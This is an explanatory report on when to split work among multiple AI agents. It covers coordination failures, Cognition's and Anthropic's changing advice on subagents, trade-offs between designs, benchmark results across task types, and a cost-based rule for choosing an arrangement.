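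The researchers then added four rules to the agents' instructions. Each agent had to name the source of every fact, ask its partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and let the partner recompute the answer before finishing. These rules recovered about 38% (±14 percentage points) of the loss. The paper reports an average improvement of 0.079 in one place and 0.037 in another, so the exact benefit is unclear.

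These were artificial two-agent puzzles, and the instructions told each agent it had only part of the information. An agent with half a maze can see that something is missing, whereas an agent in a hidden-profile problem already has a plausible answer and so has less reason to ask. This may explain why strong models did well on the puzzles while most of Anthropic's models did badly in their groups.

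An agent can also misjudge what its partner knows or needs. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) looked for clear examples of this in 242 MAST traces that contained inter-agent misalignment, and found only 39. In one, a supervisor dealt with account passwords when the agent operating Spotify needed an access token. The true share could be higher, because many of the other traces didn't show clearly enough what the partner knew or what a better action would have been. Almost all of the 242 traces came from one framework, MetaGPT.

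Ishfaq and Melo tried to train a small model on the 39 cases, but the training barely changed it. Every version of the model passed the same two of 28 test questions, so the experiment can't show whether training would help agents track what others know.

### The dispute over subagents

In June 2025, two companies published apparently opposite advice a day apart. *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued that most developers should avoid splitting work among agents. Anthropic described the research system discussed earlier, which depends on splitting work among agents.

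Yan's main example is building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The subagent assigned the background misunderstands its brief and builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the subagent assigned the bird builds one that moves the wrong way. The orchestrator then has to combine two mismatched pieces.

Yan first recommends sharing the full record of each agent's work, since a copy of the original request would omit later messages and what the orchestrator learned while planning. But the example still fails after this change. Both subagents now know which game to build, but they work at the same time and can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background have different visual styles.

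Yan concluded that every action includes unstated decisions and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. A fuller brief can fix a distorted goal, but it cannot include decisions that other subagents have not yet made. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that does everything in sequence.

Anthropic's case for separate contexts was based on broad research tasks, where subagents mostly read and don't change one another's work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that Anthropic's system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. The extra tokens may explain much of the 90.2% improvement described earlier. But Epoch AI argues that a single agent could not have used that many tokens well in one context, which would still be a reason to split the work.

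The two positions were closer than they looked, because Yan was mainly concerned with agents that write code and accepted that a subagent could usefully answer a well-defined question. Neither company compared a single agent with multiple agents on both research and coding under the same conditions.

### What the companies have said since

*Multi-Agents* (Yan, April 2026) reports that Cognition now uses several agents in its products. The arrangements that work best have one agent making all the changes while others search, advise or review. Yan still sees little real use of large groups of agents that write in parallel, and considers groups without a clear structure "mostly a distraction".

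Cognition has also released a version of Devin in which a manager divides a large job among other Devins. The other Devins write code, so this version goes beyond the single-writer rule. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and agents wrongly assumed they shared information with their subagents. One open problem Yan lists is how a subagent should report a discovery that affects the others' work.

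Anthropic has become more cautious about multi-agent systems. Its guide recommends starting with one agent and estimates that several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent work. Anthropic has seen teams work for months on elaborate multi-agent systems, then find that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well. Several agents can also take longer than one, even in parallel, because they do so much more computation.

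The guide recommends dividing work by the information each part needs rather than by type of work. One agent should write both a feature and its tests, because a separate tester wouldn't know why the code works as it does. Separate agents can research Asian and European markets, or build two components that have a well-defined interface. Anthropic therefore allows agents to write in parallel in cases where Cognition would be more reluctant.

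According to notes published by jc-aiwiki, an Anthropic engineer at a 2026 workshop in London advised developers to merge subagents into the main agent where possible, because newer models can handle more information themselves. The engineer recommended keeping a subagent only if many agents can usefully work on the problem in parallel, or if the task needs a fresh context, as a code review does.

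The workshop's example was an inventory assistant for a fictional retailer. It had three subagents, and in one failure a subagent did its task correctly but the orchestrator couldn't interpret the answer. The engineer merged two subagents into the main agent and kept the one that forecast demand. The test score rose from 62% to 92%, but the engineer also shortened the instructions from 400 lines to 15 and replaced most of the tools. With so many changes and only 12 test tasks, the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing subagents.

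Advice of this kind goes out of date. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the software around a model reflects assumptions about what the model can't do, which become wrong as models improve. When developers change models, they should therefore retest how they divide work among agents.

### Options between one agent and many

Developers can share more information among agents without giving all the work to one agent. Each way of sharing reduces a particular kind of drift and has its own drawback.

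| Arrangement | What it helps prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the full context into each subagent | Requirements missing from a brief | Every copy processes the whole history, including any mistakes in it |
| Pass each agent's full trace to the next | Hidden assumptions between successive agents | Agents have to take turns, and the record keeps growing |
| One writer with read-only helpers | Conflicting changes | The writer makes every change itself and may rely on a bad summary |
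| One writer with a fresh reviewer | Mistakes the writer has overlooked | Repeated rounds of review and some irrelevant objections |

Copying the context is expensive when the history is long. If the main agent has 100,000 tokens of history and starts ten copies, they have to process a million tokens in total before doing any new work, though providers may charge less for repeated text. The copies also begin to differ as soon as they start, so two that build the bird and the background at the same time can still choose different styles.

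Cognition lets a cheaper model do the work and consult a stronger one, which receives a full copy of the cheaper model's context. This removes the need to decide which details to pass on, but the cheaper model still has to recognise when it needs help, and Cognition's SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at this. The arrangement worked better between Claude and GPT models of similar strength. The copied context also lacks any file that model never opened, so the stronger model should ask the cheaper model to read the file before giving advice.

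Passing full traces avoids a misleading summary, but a long job will eventually exceed the context limit. In 2025, Yan proposed using a separate model to compress the history into its main events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model for this, but Yan warned that it is hard to do well. Summaries often lose instructions about what not to do, as the compaction experiments described earlier show.

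Read-only helpers can't make conflicting edits, but they can still give the writer false beliefs. For example, in the delegated searches described earlier, a subagent correctly answered a question about the wrong work. So the writer should be able to open the original source when an answer matters.

A reviewer benefits from having less context. Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each change Devin proposes, about 58% of them severe, and it works best when it hasn't seen the writer's conversation. Yan suggests that a shorter context helps the reviewer notice details, and that the reviewer is more likely to question a bad instruction that the writer followed. The earlier advice to share everything applies to agents building parts that must fit together, which a reviewer doesn't do. But the writer must check the reviewer's objections against the user's instructions, or it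 may undo something the user wanted.

Cognition's figures don't include a comparison with a reviewer that had the full conversation, or the number of false alarms. The figures show that a second review finds real bugs, but not how much of the benefit comes from the fresh context.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) offers the broadest comparison of single agents and groups. The study tested nine models on six kinds of task, with the same tools and similar limits on computation for both. The groups took four forms: independent agents whose answers a program simply joined, an orchestrator with subagents, agents that debated as equals, and a mixture of orchestration and debate.

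| Task | Single agent's score | Change with an orchestrator | Change with the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 0.318 | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 0.522 | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% | −39.1% |

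The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so the financial score rose by 28 percentage points, from 0.349 to 0.631. The average change across all tasks and kinds of group was −0.3%.

In the financial tasks, one subagent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, without waiting for each other's conclusions. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The orchestrated version assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

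Kim and colleagues rated the two tasks almost equally complex, at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference in results therefore seems to depend on whether the steps rely on one another, and difficulty alone doesn't make a task a good candidate for delegation.

They also estimate that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less room for improvement. This rule is weak because one of the two numbers used to calculate the threshold is so uncertain that it could be zero or negative. The table also has exceptions. On office tasks, debating agents did better than a single agent that scored 63%, while on command-line tasks, an orchestrator did worse than a single agent that scored 34%.

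Their full formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases. It predicted scores much less accurately, explaining about 37% of the variation. A simpler formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%.

The study also reports that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for an orchestrated group. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination problems. Groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

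All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each. But a newer experiment also found a benefit from independent work. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 software projects and share ideas in a forum. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned area found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the forum agents found were outside those areas, and within them the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. If one agent missed a flaw, the others' work was unaffected.

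### A rule for choosing

Developers can choose an arrangement by asking three questions in order:

1. Does one part depend on a decision made in another? If so, give both parts to one agent, or let one agent make the changes while others search and review. If the parts are independent and involve a lot of reading, use subagents.
2. Could important facts change before an agent uses them? If so, keep the reading and the action together, or have a program check the facts immediately before the action.
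3. How costly would a wrong action be? If it would be expensive or hard to undo, let subagents propose it, but require a check by someone with the full request and the current facts.

The advice on dependence has the best support, since it fits the results for finance and Minecraft and the parallel coding experiments in the previous section. But a developer can't always tell in advance which parts of a task depend on each other. The evidence for letting one agent write while others help is weaker because it comes mostly from Cognition's own experience.

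In the shop, one agent should handle the price conversion, because the code for the database, the checkout and the public interface must be consistent about where each price is converted. Subagents could first find every place where the code uses a price. If the owner instead wanted to compare prices at 30 competitors, each subagent could study a few shops.

The advice on changing facts is based on the theory and on tests of version checks. No experiment has compared one agent with several while varying how fast facts change. Delegation could help if parallel work shortens the time between reading and acting, but each handoff adds time and another chance to lose an update.

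The cost of a mistake matters in two ways. Suppose a correct result is worth *V*, a wrong one costs *L*, and delegation changes the chance of success by Δ*p* and adds Δ*C* to the cost. Delegation is worthwhile if

Δ*p* × (*V* + *L*) > Δ*C*.

In the financial tasks, Δ*p* was 0.28. If one agent costs $1 and a group costs $4, delegation is worth the extra $3 when *V* + *L* is more than about $11. The extra tokens are therefore a minor expense for an important analysis. When delegation lowers the chance of success, as in Minecraft, Δ*p* is negative, and higher stakes make delegation an even worse choice.

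To use the formula, developers need to measure Δ*p* on their own tasks. They should also give the single agent the same total compute budget as the group, or they may mistake the benefit of more computation for the benefit of more agents.
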